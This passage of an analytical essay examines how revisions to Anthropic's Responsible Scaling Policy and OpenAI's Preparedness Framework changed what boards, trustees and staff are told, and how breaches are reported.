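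The old rule required notice before launch but set no minimum period, so Anthropic could have complied by sending the documents an hour beforehand, and nobody had to read them or reply. A Risk Report may also be more useful to a director than the documents it replaced. A Capability Report argued that a model was far from a threshold, whereas a Risk Report has to assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, which is much closer to the question a board should be asking. The change therefore softened the timing and trigger of the duty to notify, while its effect on content was mixed. Anthropic could have kept advance notice for major new models alongside the periodic report.

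### Who decides that marginal risk plays a "major role"

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report when marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward".

This argument needs a second opinion. Suppose Anthropic finds that its new model could help someone make a chemical weapon, but a rival's public model already gives nearly the same help. Anthropic might reason that holding its own model back would prevent very little harm, and it could well be right. But the rival can reason the same way about Anthropic, and if every developer does so, none of them ever has grounds to stop.

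Version 2.2 already allowed for this reasoning in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic attached the footnote to the rule on changing the policy, which suggests, though not explicitly, that the board would have had to approve lower safeguards after consulting the trust. If so, version 3.0 changed the trust's role from advising to approving for arguments of this kind.

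The scope of the new approval right depends on the word "major". Version 3.0 requires approval from the board and the trust only when the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision. If it plays a smaller role, the chief executive and the RSO can still decide without that approval. A lower threshold applies to what Anthropic must explain. When it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead "partly" by marginal risk, it has to add an account of its competitors, the benefits of proceeding and its own advocacy. GovAI combines the two thresholds in its summary, which applies the approval rule whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, a stronger rule than the one Anthropic adopted.

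Approval by the RSO and the chief executive is normally sufficient, but Anthropic does not name anyone to judge whether it is sufficient in a particular case. The RSO's job description comes closest to assigning that role, since it includes judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. The RSO and the chief executive also approve the report in which the reasoning appears, so in practice they are likely to make this decision themselves.

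Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic handles a very similar problem by letting the trust act on its own judgment. Some reports need outside review if they are "significantly redacted", meaning that their redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. A report meets that test if the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks it does, so the trustees don't have to persuade management. If Anthropic had used the same rule for marginal risk, the trust could have chosen to review a decision itself.

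The rule may also affect how Anthropic describes its risks. The chief executive and the RSO can avoid a vote by concluding that the absolute risk is low, because then the comparison with competitors hardly matters. GovAI noticed a comparable incentive in the old policy, under which admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. The incentive is presumably weaker now, because a vote by two friendly bodies is far less burdensome than a pause.

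Some checks apply when Anthropic relies even partly on marginal risk in the circumstances described above. It must explain how the comparison entered its assessment, and the board and the Trust both receive the report. A trustee could ask whether Anthropic would have gone ahead if no competitor had a comparable model. If not, marginal risk surely played a major role. But the policy does not include this test, and under the ordinary procedure the trustee would be asking after the chief executive and the RSO had approved the report.

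Many of the models in a Risk Report are already public by the time Anthropic publishes it. The policy does not specify whether Anthropic would have to withdraw a model, stop training the next one or just rewrite the report if the board or the trust refused to approve it. It also does not explain how the rule works when Anthropic relies on marginal risk to release a model between reports, since there may be no new report to approve. The most natural reading is that the decision should wait for the next report, and Anthropic could clarify this by adding a sentence.

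### What the trust gained in April 2026

Version 3.2 took effect about nine weeks after the rewrite, and almost all of its changes concerned the trust. Anthropic now has to brief the trustees regularly, arrange an outside review of a Risk Report when they request one, and get their approval for the reviewers it selects.

The briefings cover "plans and developments" related to Risk Reports, including model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. The plans matter most, because a trustee who learns that a much stronger model is in training has more time to think than the old rule guaranteed. This may make up for much of what the trust lost in February. But "regularly" could mean every month or twice a year, and a briefing is not the same as receiving the internal criticism in writing. Anthropic describes the change as formalizing a requirement, so some briefings may already have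 been taking place. The RSP gives the board no matching right, perhaps because Anthropic expects directors to hear such things in the normal course of their work.

The power to request an outside review also helps the trustees assess work outside their expertise. They are independent, but a former central banker and an astrophysicist can't be expected to find a flaw in a biology evaluation unaided. Under version 3.0, an outside review was compulsory only when a report had significant redactions and covered a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. GovAI called that a very high bar. Since version 3.2, the trust has been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report.

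The reviewer then sees the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days and lets the reviewer publish criticism, including of how Anthropic handled the review, as long as it doesn't reveal confidential information. A review requested by the trust can be "public or private", but the policy doesn't give the trust that choice, and a private review would inform only the trustees.

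Anthropic used to select reviewers "in consultation with" the board and the trust. It now needs the trust's approval, but still only consults the board. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. The trust can reject a reviewer who meets these conditions but seems too comfortable with the company. It can't appoint its own candidate, though it could presumably keep refusing until Anthropic proposed someone it liked.

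Timing limits the value of these reviews. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, so their comments may arrive a month later. When marginal risk plays a major role, the trustees could vote before the experts have reported. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. Meanwhile, because the policy sets no deadline for the trustees' approval, they could request a review and delay their vote until they have read it. In the ordinary case, where they have no vote, they could only raise objections afterwards.

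The changelog for version 3.2 describes the new powers in one sentence and doesn't explain why Anthropic granted them. They partly address a complaint in GovAI's review of version 3.0, that the company still set its own goals, judged its own progress and faced independent review only under narrow conditions. The trustees may have asked for more, or Anthropic may not have finished the arrangements in February, but the public record doesn't settle the question.

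Anthropic is also not required to publish the trust's opinion of a Risk Report. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of the company's progress toward its charter, does end with a commentary from the trust. If the trustees felt ignored, they could at least say so there, though an annual commentary is poorly suited to urgent objections.

### What "consultation" leaves out

All of these rights depend on the rule that the board approves changes to the RSP after consulting the trust. That rule has barely changed since 2023. From version 2.0 on, the chief executive and the RSO propose the changes.

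Anthropic does not say how long the trustees get to review a draft during consultation, whether they see a full comparison with the old text, or whether anyone has to answer their objections. It also doesn't promise to publish their advice. The changelog entry for version 3.0 does not record what the trust thought of that revision, the biggest in the policy's history. An outsider reading the policy documents cannot tell whether the trust supported the changes or objected and was overruled.

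This makes the trust's newer powers less secure. The trust can refuse to approve a Risk Report or a reviewer, but it cannot veto an amendment that would remove those powers. The board could approve such an amendment after hearing the trust's objections. It would be strange for the board to do this casually, since the trustees elect most of the directors and could respond by replacing some of them. That is still a much clumsier defence than a rule requiring the trust's consent to any reduction in its powers.

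Anthropic has also moved some matters outside the rule that the board must approve changes to the policy. Version 2.0 did this with the choice of evaluations, and version 3.0 did something similar with plans for future safeguards. Under version 2.2, the required safeguards were in the policy itself, so lowering them required the board's approval. Many of the company's goals are now in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic shares with the board and the trust, but the RSP does not require the board to approve revisions to it. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it has failed to reach it.

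In April 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced a goal of launching ambitious security research projects with more detailed goals for running them. The revision looks harmless because Anthropic had already launched the projects, and holding a board vote on every edit to a document full of near-term targets would be tedious. But Anthropic could also lower a goal without a board vote, so whether the policy-change rule has weakened depends on what it still covers as well as on its wording.

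### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that a careful developer that pauses alone faces a collective action problem. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. In the new introduction, Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk, and that a developer that pauses alone may lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The rewrite was therefore a precaution against a future in which the old commitments would do harm.

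Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. According to GovAI, he also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that the highest level of security against theft by states was not currently possible. If so, a promise to reach that level before training a certain kind of model amounts to a promise not to train such a model, whether or not its writers saw it that way.

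An appendix retains some commitments to delay. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will match their overall safety or delay until it can. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies. It does not name anyone to decide this, and the appendix contains no separate duty to tell the board or the trust about the decision. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances too.

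Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were rather negative about the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it. They still thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. This worried them less because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and because the escape clause in the old footnote had always made the commitment conditional. They preferred that Anthropic say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new reports, especially for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally.

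Their most relevant criticism was a modest suggestion that Anthropic could require board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They said this kind of procedural commitment would be relatively little burden. It would go further than restoring the old notice, because the directors would have to agree to such a release whatever argument the company used to justify it. Anthropic had not adopted this requirement by version 3.4, whose approval rule still covers only decisions in which marginal risk plays a major role.

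Other critics were more concerned with whether Anthropic could be trusted. Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises and how far it had benefited from people who relied on them. Karnofsky partly accepts this criticism in his essay, acknowledging that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The admission is candid, but it leaves readers unsure which of the current commitments will later be described in similar terms.

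The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticized Anthropic after an AI safety bill it had drafted was leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Calvin's complaints included version 3.0 of the RSP, which Calvin said had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk.

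Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on October 21. In Mowshowitz's summary, he accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better but defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, and that its record shows it is willing to make sacrifices for safety. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of his nine examples. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Amodei thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

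If that account is right, Anthropic can make costly, cautious decisions without a rule requiring them. Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions had been costly, though he thought other legitimate considerations had compelled the company to make several of them. But a duty to inform the board is mainly useful when the chief executive's judgment is poor, and a list of good decisions is weak evidence about those occasions.

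A developer may need flexibility to revise its safeguards when competitors or the science of testing change in ways it did not foresee, but it needs much less flexibility over when to send its own directors a report. Sending the report before a launch would delay the launch by a few days at most, and the practice would be worthwhile even if no competitor did the same. The collective action argument therefore doesn't justify this change either, and Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite don't separately explain why it dropped "before moving forward".

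## Anthropic: what staff are told and how they can report a breach

If the chief executive keeps a problem from the board, employees can still raise it if they know about it and have somewhere safe to report it. Anthropic makes promises on both points in the RSP. Ordinary staff now see far more of Anthropic's risk assessments than they did in 2025, though less than version 3.0 promised them in February 2026. They also have more choice about where to report a breach, but Anthropic has dropped its promise to publish information about those reports.

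### What staff may read

In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) promised to publish test results after a model's release where possible, but made no separate promise to staff. It also planned that, before it trained an ASL-3 model, only people who needed to know its training techniques would have access to them.

By version 2.2, Anthropic was promising its "regular-clearance" staff summaries of Capability and Safeguards Reports, without any highly sensitive material. A smaller group got nearly complete copies so it could point out technical safety issues. The policy doesn't define regular clearance, but the term presumably means the ordinary level, since Anthropic's security plans from October 2024 described several clearance levels with different permissions for different roles.

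In version 3.0, Anthropic promised all regular-clearance staff the final Risk Report with nothing removed. It replaced this promise four and a half months later, in version 3.4. Anthropic then guaranteed the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and promised regular-clearance staff in general a minimally redacted one.

| Versions | Regular-clearance staff | A smaller group |
| --- | --- | --- |
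| 2.2 | Redacted summaries of Capability and Safeguards Reports | Minimally redacted reports, for a "subset" of no stated size |
| 3.0 to 3.3 | Unredacted Risk Reports | No separate rule |
| 3.4 | Minimally redacted Risk Reports | Unredacted Risk Reports, for at least 200 employees |

So version 3.4 weakened the duty compared with 3.0 but left it stronger than in 2.2, the last version before the rewrite. The latest changelog entry shows only the weakening.

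Anthropic says in its changelog that it made the July change because some information may be both material to the risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer people inside the company should have it, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth". This concern is reasonable, because a Risk Report covers how the company protects its model weights, and every additional reader could leak that information or be pressured into revealing it. Restricting the full version may even make it more complete, since writers who know that thousands of people will read a report may leave out the most sensitive evidence, which would keep it from the board too.

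A minimum of 200 people is still low for a company of this size. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* put Anthropic's headcount at roughly 5,000 in June 2026, which would make 200 people about 4% of the staff. That headcount is a loose figure from a secondary source, but even with 4,000 employees the share would be only 5%. A fixed minimum also covers a smaller share of staff as the company grows. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported a headcount of 300, apparently in late 2023, when 200 people would have been two-thirds of the company. At 10,000 employees, they would be 2%. Anthropic can share the full report more widely than it has promised to, but a minimum percentage, or a list of teams that must receive the report, would have kept pace with hiring.

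### Who can tell that a redaction hides too much?

Anthropic relies on these readers to object if the public version leaves out too much, so the size of the group matters. Anthropic describes them as "a large number of employees" in both 3.0 and 3.4, but the phrase meant all regular-clearance staff in 3.0 and means a guaranteed minimum of 200 in 3.4.

A Risk Report might conclude that criminals are unlikely to steal Anthropic's model weights, and Anthropic might remove from both the public and general staff versions a passage about an exercise in which hired attackers got further than expected. Under version 3.0, any engineer with regular clearance could have compared the full report with the public one and objected. Under version 3.4, the engineer can see that something is missing, because Anthropic now also has to disclose each redaction in the public version, but only someone with the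 full report can tell whether the missing passage undermines the conclusion.

One objection may be enough, so 200 readers could suffice, depending on how likely each is to notice a problem and speak up. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one objection would be about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be only 18% with 200 readers, compared with over 99% with 5,000.

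In practice, readers influence each other, and most of the 5,000 employees would never open the document. About 200 attentive specialists might well do better than the whole company. But Anthropic doesn't specify who the 200 are or who picks them, so they could be safety researchers inclined to disagree or managers responsible for the launch.

The smaller group also makes anonymity harder to keep. An employee who complains about a passage that only 200 people have seen is one of 200 possible complainants. Under version 3.0, there would have been thousands. If the passage concerns virology, there may be only a dozen plausible complainants.

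Staff can only raise concerns. Management, the board or the trust still decides whether a report is "significantly redacted", and the policy gives staff no dedicated route to the trustees. When a report gets an outside review, the reviewer also assesses the redactions and can report whether any bear on a disagreement with Anthropic. In those cases, the reviewer is a good substitute for a worried employee, but not all reports are reviewed.

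Employees receive the final report, so they see it after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. The policy doesn't guarantee any particular employee a chance to give internal feedback on the draft.

### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer most of the responsibility for reporting failures. The officer had to send the board and the trust a quarterly report on how the company was carrying out the policy, "explicitly noting any deficiencies", and had to tell them sooner about substantial failures. Anthropic also promised a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, but only "as part of reaching ASL-3". Version 2.2, which was in force when the company first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, already included this channel.

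The rewrite changed nearly every part of the process.

| Part of the process | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives a staff report | The RSO | A choice of recipients, including the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO |
| If the report is about the RSO | Anthropic has a way to escalate it to one or more directors | At least one recipient is a director |
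| What Anthropic investigates | Potential breaches, "reported or otherwise identified" | Reports it receives, and promptly |
| What it writes down | Corrective action on substantiated reports | Each report and the findings |
| Regular update to the board | "Regularly", on substantial cases and overall trends | Quarterly, on reports of potential breaches, substantiated or not |
| Prompt notice to the board | Any case of noncompliance that poses material risk | A substantiated report that involves a material safety risk |
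| Information for the public | Anthropic "will" periodically release information on internal reports | Anthropic "may" give notice of a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk |

The choice of recipients is probably the best of these changes, because a report of a breach will often concern something the RSO has already approved, and even an honest officer is a poor judge of such a complaint. A second recipient helps, although the executive could be the chief executive, who also takes part in those approvals.

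The rule on complaints about the RSO may offer less independence than it seems to. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the procedure in force that December sent complaints about the RSO, then Jared Kaplan, to Anthropic's president. The president also sits on the board, so the same arrangement would satisfy the newer requirement that one recipient be a director, since the RSP doesn't require that director to come from outside management.

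Under version 2.2, the RSO decided which cases were "substantial" enough to bring to the board. Directors now also hear about weak and rejected complaints every quarter. These can be useful when taken together, because five complaints about the same team in three months suggest a problem even if Anthropic can't prove any of them.

### When the board hears urgently

The duty to notify the board promptly became narrower, though perhaps by less than the wording suggests. In version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to notify the board promptly of "any cases of noncompliance that pose material risk". Since version 3.0, the duty has applied only once Anthropic determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

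Suppose an employee reports on March 1 that a customer has been using a model without the required filters, and Anthropic needs three weeks to confirm it. Under the current rule, Anthropic need not tell the board until about March 22, unless a quarterly update comes first. Under version 2.2, whether it had to tell the board sooner depends on whether an unconfirmed report counted as a "case of noncompliance". It may not have, because the same list uses "potential instances of noncompliance" for suspicions. If so, the current rule mostly spells out a condition that version 2.2 already implied.

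The change more clearly weakens the duty to notify the board when nobody reports a breach. The old duty covered any case, however Anthropic discovered it, but the new one depends on a report. If an internal review finds that the company skipped a required test, the text no longer clearly requires Anthropic to notify the board promptly. An employee could report the finding, and a sensible company would tell its directors anyway, but the old duty did not depend on either. The earlier version also made the RSO responsible for notifying the board, while the current one gives that duty to Anthropic as a whole.

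The first RSP entitled the trust to the quarterly account of deficiencies, but by version 2.2 Anthropic promised reports on breaches only to the board. This change probably dates from October 2024, because the changelog describes the next two revisions as changes to capability thresholds and a security footnote. The trust gained new powers in April 2026, but the policy doesn't list breaches among the subjects of its regular briefings. Reports of breaches would help the trustees judge whether the directors they elect are doing their job.

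### What counts as a breach

A channel for reporting noncompliance covers only breaches of rules, and version 3.0 has fewer firm rules. For instance, all full-time employees receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, so they can see when the company misses one of its goals. But the goals aren't binding, so missing one is not in itself a breach.

Safeguards are a less obvious example. Under version 2.2, releasing a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards without those safeguards or an adequate interim substitute clearly violated the policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised either to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. An employee who finds that a filter has been off for a month might therefore be told that nobody has broken the policy, provided the next report mentions it. The employee could still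 argue that Anthropic had not made the promised "strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but that would be much harder to prove.

Version 2.2 partly addressed this problem in a footnote, where Anthropic promised staff ways to raise any issue related to the policy, including the overall level of risk from its models. Staff could use these channels to say that the company was following its rules but the risk was still too high. Version 3.0 has no equivalent promise. Employees can presumably still raise such worries in a meeting or a work chat, as most probably would, but those are poor options for someone who is afraid to be named.

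Anthropic's separate RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy now gives employees a way to ask informally about a possible violation. An employee who is unsure whether the month without a filter was a breach, for example, can ask without accusing anyone. The update that added this option also expanded the reporting channels and brought the policy into line with version 3.0 of the RSP. Anthropic released it to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on March 24. The company's description mentions only possible RSP violations, though, so the option doesn't replace the old route for broader worries about risk.

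### What critics wanted to know

Anthropic first published its reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI welcomed this, partly because Anthropic did so without a scandal or a regulator forcing it to. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, and four of the six major AI companies had not published theirs in full. AIWI also credited Anthropic with being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its internal whistleblowing system.

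Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. The policy covered only suspected breaches of the RSP, and Anthropic left other misconduct to unpublished policies. AIWI found this division confusing. It was also unsure how far the policy covered research partners and on what legal basis Anthropic considered internal reports protected from retaliation.

Retaliation is a serious concern for anyone deciding whether to use an internal channel. AIWI cites figures from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs a large whistleblower programme. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the person had reported internally first, but people who had done so made up 95% of documented retaliation cases. If the two sets were comparable, people who reported internally first would have faced retaliation at about six times the rate of those who didn't. The sets probably aren't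 very comparable, since one consists of successes and the other of complaints, but employees would still have good reason to want evidence that their company's channel is safe.

The most useful evidence would be a record of how the channel has worked. AIWI asked Anthropic to publish the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. Anthropic had informally shared some usage information in a review with METR, an independent evaluator, and AIWI wanted such sharing to become regular.

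At the time, version 2.2 already committed Anthropic to "periodically release information on internal reports of potential instances of non-compliance". Two months later, the company dropped that commitment in the same rewrite that gave the board better information about the reporting channel. The remaining provision allows Anthropic to give public notice of a substantiated breach involving a material safety risk, which it could have done anyway.

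The public could now miss lapses like those Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the RSP. The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it may have been right. But incomplete testing can make a model look less capable than it is, and outsiders could consider that possibility only because Anthropic had disclosed the lapses.

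If Anthropic judged these shortfalls the same way today, none would meet the current condition for public notice. Anthropic would still disclose some information in its Risk Reports, which must discuss noteworthy changes in safeguards and missed Roadmap goals. But a procedural failure such as a late test could easily fall outside both categories.

### Speaking outside the company

The first RSP offered no protection to employees who raised safety concerns publicly. Versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 all contain the same commitment on non-disparagement agreements, in which someone agrees not to criticize a company. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, that clause can't forbid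 raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

Allowing former employees to disclose that they signed an agreement matters because outsiders could otherwise mistake their silence for contentment. Outsiders who know an agreement exists can at least ask what it covers.

The clause covers criticism, though, and doesn't mention confidentiality. A former employee could say publicly that a Risk Report was misleading and still have a duty not to reveal the redacted passage that proves it. If Anthropic denied the claim, outsiders would have little basis for deciding who was right. Current employees with the full report could check the claim without anyone publishing secrets, which is another reason why the number of them matters.

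### Procedures for an emergency

All of these reporting routes depend on having time to write and investigate a report. Earlier versions of the RSP also dealt with emergencies. In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to document and test its internal safety procedures, including how it would pause training and respond to vulnerabilities in released models. If a model surpassed the next safety level during training, the company had to lock down access to its weights at once. The chief executive and the head of information security, among others, then had to meet immediately to decide whether to delete the weights.

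By version 2.2, the policy no longer required an immediate meeting, but it kept the promise to prepare. Anthropic promised to develop procedures and run exercises for three kinds of incident: a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) or vulnerability in a released model. It also promised to prepare "internal stakeholders" for a possible pause.

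Version 3.0 contains none of this, and Anthropic had not restored it by version 3.4. The changelog doesn't mention the deletion. The first scenario arguably lost its purpose when the company dropped its commitment to pause at set thresholds, but the other two are as relevant as before. Anthropic may well still have and rehearse the procedures, perhaps under its security programme or because a law requires it.

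An exercise can reveal problems that a written duty to notify doesn't, such as that the only person able to shut off a model is on a plane, or that two executives each thought the other would call the board. If hackers stole the weights of Anthropic's best model even though the company had followed every rule, the RSP would impose no specific duty to notify. There would be no noncompliance to report, so the clause on promptly notifying the board would not apply.

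## OpenAI: from regular reports to the board to oversight by a committee

OpenAI's first framework included a procedure for emergencies and a yearly drill to practise for them, both of which Anthropic's policy now lacks. The framework also required OpenAI's safety researchers to report to the board every month. OpenAI dropped the monthly report and the drills in April 2025. A committee of the board now has to ask for papers that the whole board was once due to receive automatically. The committee has also gained more power to stop a release, but OpenAI has not written that power into the framework.

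### A monthly report to the board

OpenAI published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, about a month after its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. After Altman's dismissal and return, people wanted to know what OpenAI's directors would be told and what they could do about it. Mowshowitz discussed this in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

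OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the Preparedness team, the technical staff who tested models and forecast their risks, to provide "a monthly report (sent to the SAG, Leadership and BoD)". The SAG was the Safety Advisory Group, and the BoD was the board of directors. The report covered test results, signs of misuse, early warnings about future models and any protective steps the team recommended.

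The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then assessed each case, such as a proposal to raise a model's risk rating. Its chair was to forward the case to OpenAI's leadership with a draft of possible next steps, and also share it with the board. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated, was to make the final decision. The board could reverse that decision and order a different course if it saw the need.

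OpenAI promised that the board "will receive appropriate documentation (i.e., without needing to proactively ask)". This was probably the most valuable promise in the chain, because it gave the directors a source of information other than the chief executive. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's announcement that the SAG would send reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors".

The promise had some weak points. The SAG's chair, the leadership or the board could each "adjust this cadence as needed", so the chief executive could have made the monthly report yearly without amending the framework. Somebody also had to decide which documents were "appropriate". The SAG itself had little independence. Leadership appointed its members after consulting the board, and could make decisions without the SAG, which OpenAI said could not "filibuster".

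If a severe risk developed rapidly, the Preparedness team could request that the SAG process its report urgently, and the SAG's chair "should also coordinate with OpenAI Leadership" on an immediate response. The clause set no deadline and did not mention the board, but the board was still supposed to receive a copy of the case under the ordinary process.

In OpenAI's hypothetical example of the fast track, the Preparedness team discovers a better prompting technique and forecasts that a model still in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for the fast track, the SAG and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has adequate protections. The board reviews the decision and lets it stand. OpenAI faced a fairly similar situation in August 2026 with a model called Astra, but by then the company had replaced the beta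 framework.

### What version 2 kept

OpenAI made two board-level changes before version 2. In May 2024, it announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). That September, it gave the SSC authority to delay releases and said company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. These briefings were tied to releases rather than a regular schedule, and version 2 also moved toward reporting by release.

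In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "makes expert recommendations", OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "provides oversight of these decisions". The table compares the clauses that set out these roles with their earlier versions.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Change |
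| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular report | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the board | None | Removed |
| Report before a deployment | No separate report | Capabilities Report, to the SAG | Added |
| The SAG's advice | Chair "will forward" it to leadership, "sharing also" with the board | It "will go to OpenAI Leadership" | Softened (fewer recipients) |
| Papers for the board | Board "will receive" them unasked | None | Removed |
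| Oversight on request | Board "will be given visibility into processes" and "can" require reports | The same, for the SSC | Kept, with a committee in place of the board |
| Reversing a decision | Board "may" | Board "may" | Kept |
| Urgent risks | Preparedness team "can request" a fast track | "we can request" a fast track | Kept, with no named sender |
| Safety drills | SAG "will call for" them, with a recommended minimum of one a year | None | Removed |
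| Choosing the SAG | Leadership, "in consultation with the BoD" | Leadership | Consultation removed |
| Outside checks on tests | Third parties audit evaluations | Third parties evaluate some models, "when available and feasible" | Softened |
| Staff access | Reports and decisions "visible" within OpenAI, with redactions | Staff "may also request and receive a summary" | Softened |
| Staff concerns | None | "Any employee can raise concerns" | Added |
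| Safeguards loosened after a rival's move | None | OpenAI must "publicly acknowledge" it | Added |
| Review of the framework | No schedule | "at least once a year" | Added |

In one passage of the beta, OpenAI promised to send the board documents without being asked. In another, it promised the board "visibility into processes" and a right to demand reports. Version 2 dropped the first passage and kept the second almost word for word.

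A right to demand reports is most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. Suppose OpenAI's testers forecast in January that a model due in June will be able to run cyberattacks by itself. Under the beta, the directors would have read the forecast in the next monthly report. Under version 2, OpenAI might respond to the forecast by testing the model during development, and the results would go to the SAG and then to leadership. The framework doesn't require anyone to send them to the SSC, which might first hear about the problem at a briefing shortly before the release. By then the committee would have lost months in which it could have asked for stronger safeguards, and its information would come from leadership.

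The newer arrangement has some merit. Monthly reports easily become routine and directors stop reading them, while a briefing before a release comes when there is a decision to make. A small committee may also read more carefully than a full board, though OpenAI could have kept the monthly reports and sent them to the committee.

Version 2 extended formal reporting to some systems that OpenAI does not sell. OpenAI must complete the new Capabilities Report before any covered deployment, including internal-only use of significant agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. A second document, the Safeguards Report, must describe how each risk could arise, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG therefore probably receives better evidence than before, though the framework doesn't require that directors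 receive the same reports.

### The fast track and the drills

Under the beta, an urgent case would reach the board because the SAG's chair had to share every case with it. Version 2 appears to keep the fast track for urgent cases but has no such rule, so OpenAI could follow the procedure in an emergency, from first warning to final decision, without telling any director.

The new sender, "we", is also harder to hold to account. The beta named the Preparedness team for both the fast track and the monthly report, so OpenAI could not have dissolved the team without reassigning those duties or breaking its own rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, version 2 assigns the team no reporting duty that closing it would have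 interrupted.

When OpenAI dropped the drills, it listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among the key changes and wrote that it was turning to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as "a more durable approach". Red-teaming is a reasonable way to test safeguards, but in the beta OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory" for emergencies and to test how the organization would respond under "the pressures of our business or our culture". Red-teaming can show that a filter fails, but not whether a manager would immediately report the failure to the chief executive, or whether the chief executive would then cancel a launch.

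### What staff may ask for

In the beta, OpenAI promised to make the framework's reports and decisions "visible" within the company, with redactions for compartmentalized research. Employees now have to request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

A summary leaves out detail that a specialist might need to find a mistake. Employees also have to know that there is one to request, and asking for it identifies them as having doubts. But if the SAG recommended stronger safeguards and OpenAI released the model without them, an employee who read the recommendation in the summary could see that leadership had overruled its own advisers. Anthropic's staff get a longer document, but Anthropic has no comparable group whose advice they could check against the outcome.

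Version 2 also gave every employee a way to raise concerns about possible violations of the framework "or about its implementation", through OpenAI's separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and "appropriately investigate" possible violations, however it learns of them, and to take corrective action on reports that it substantiates.

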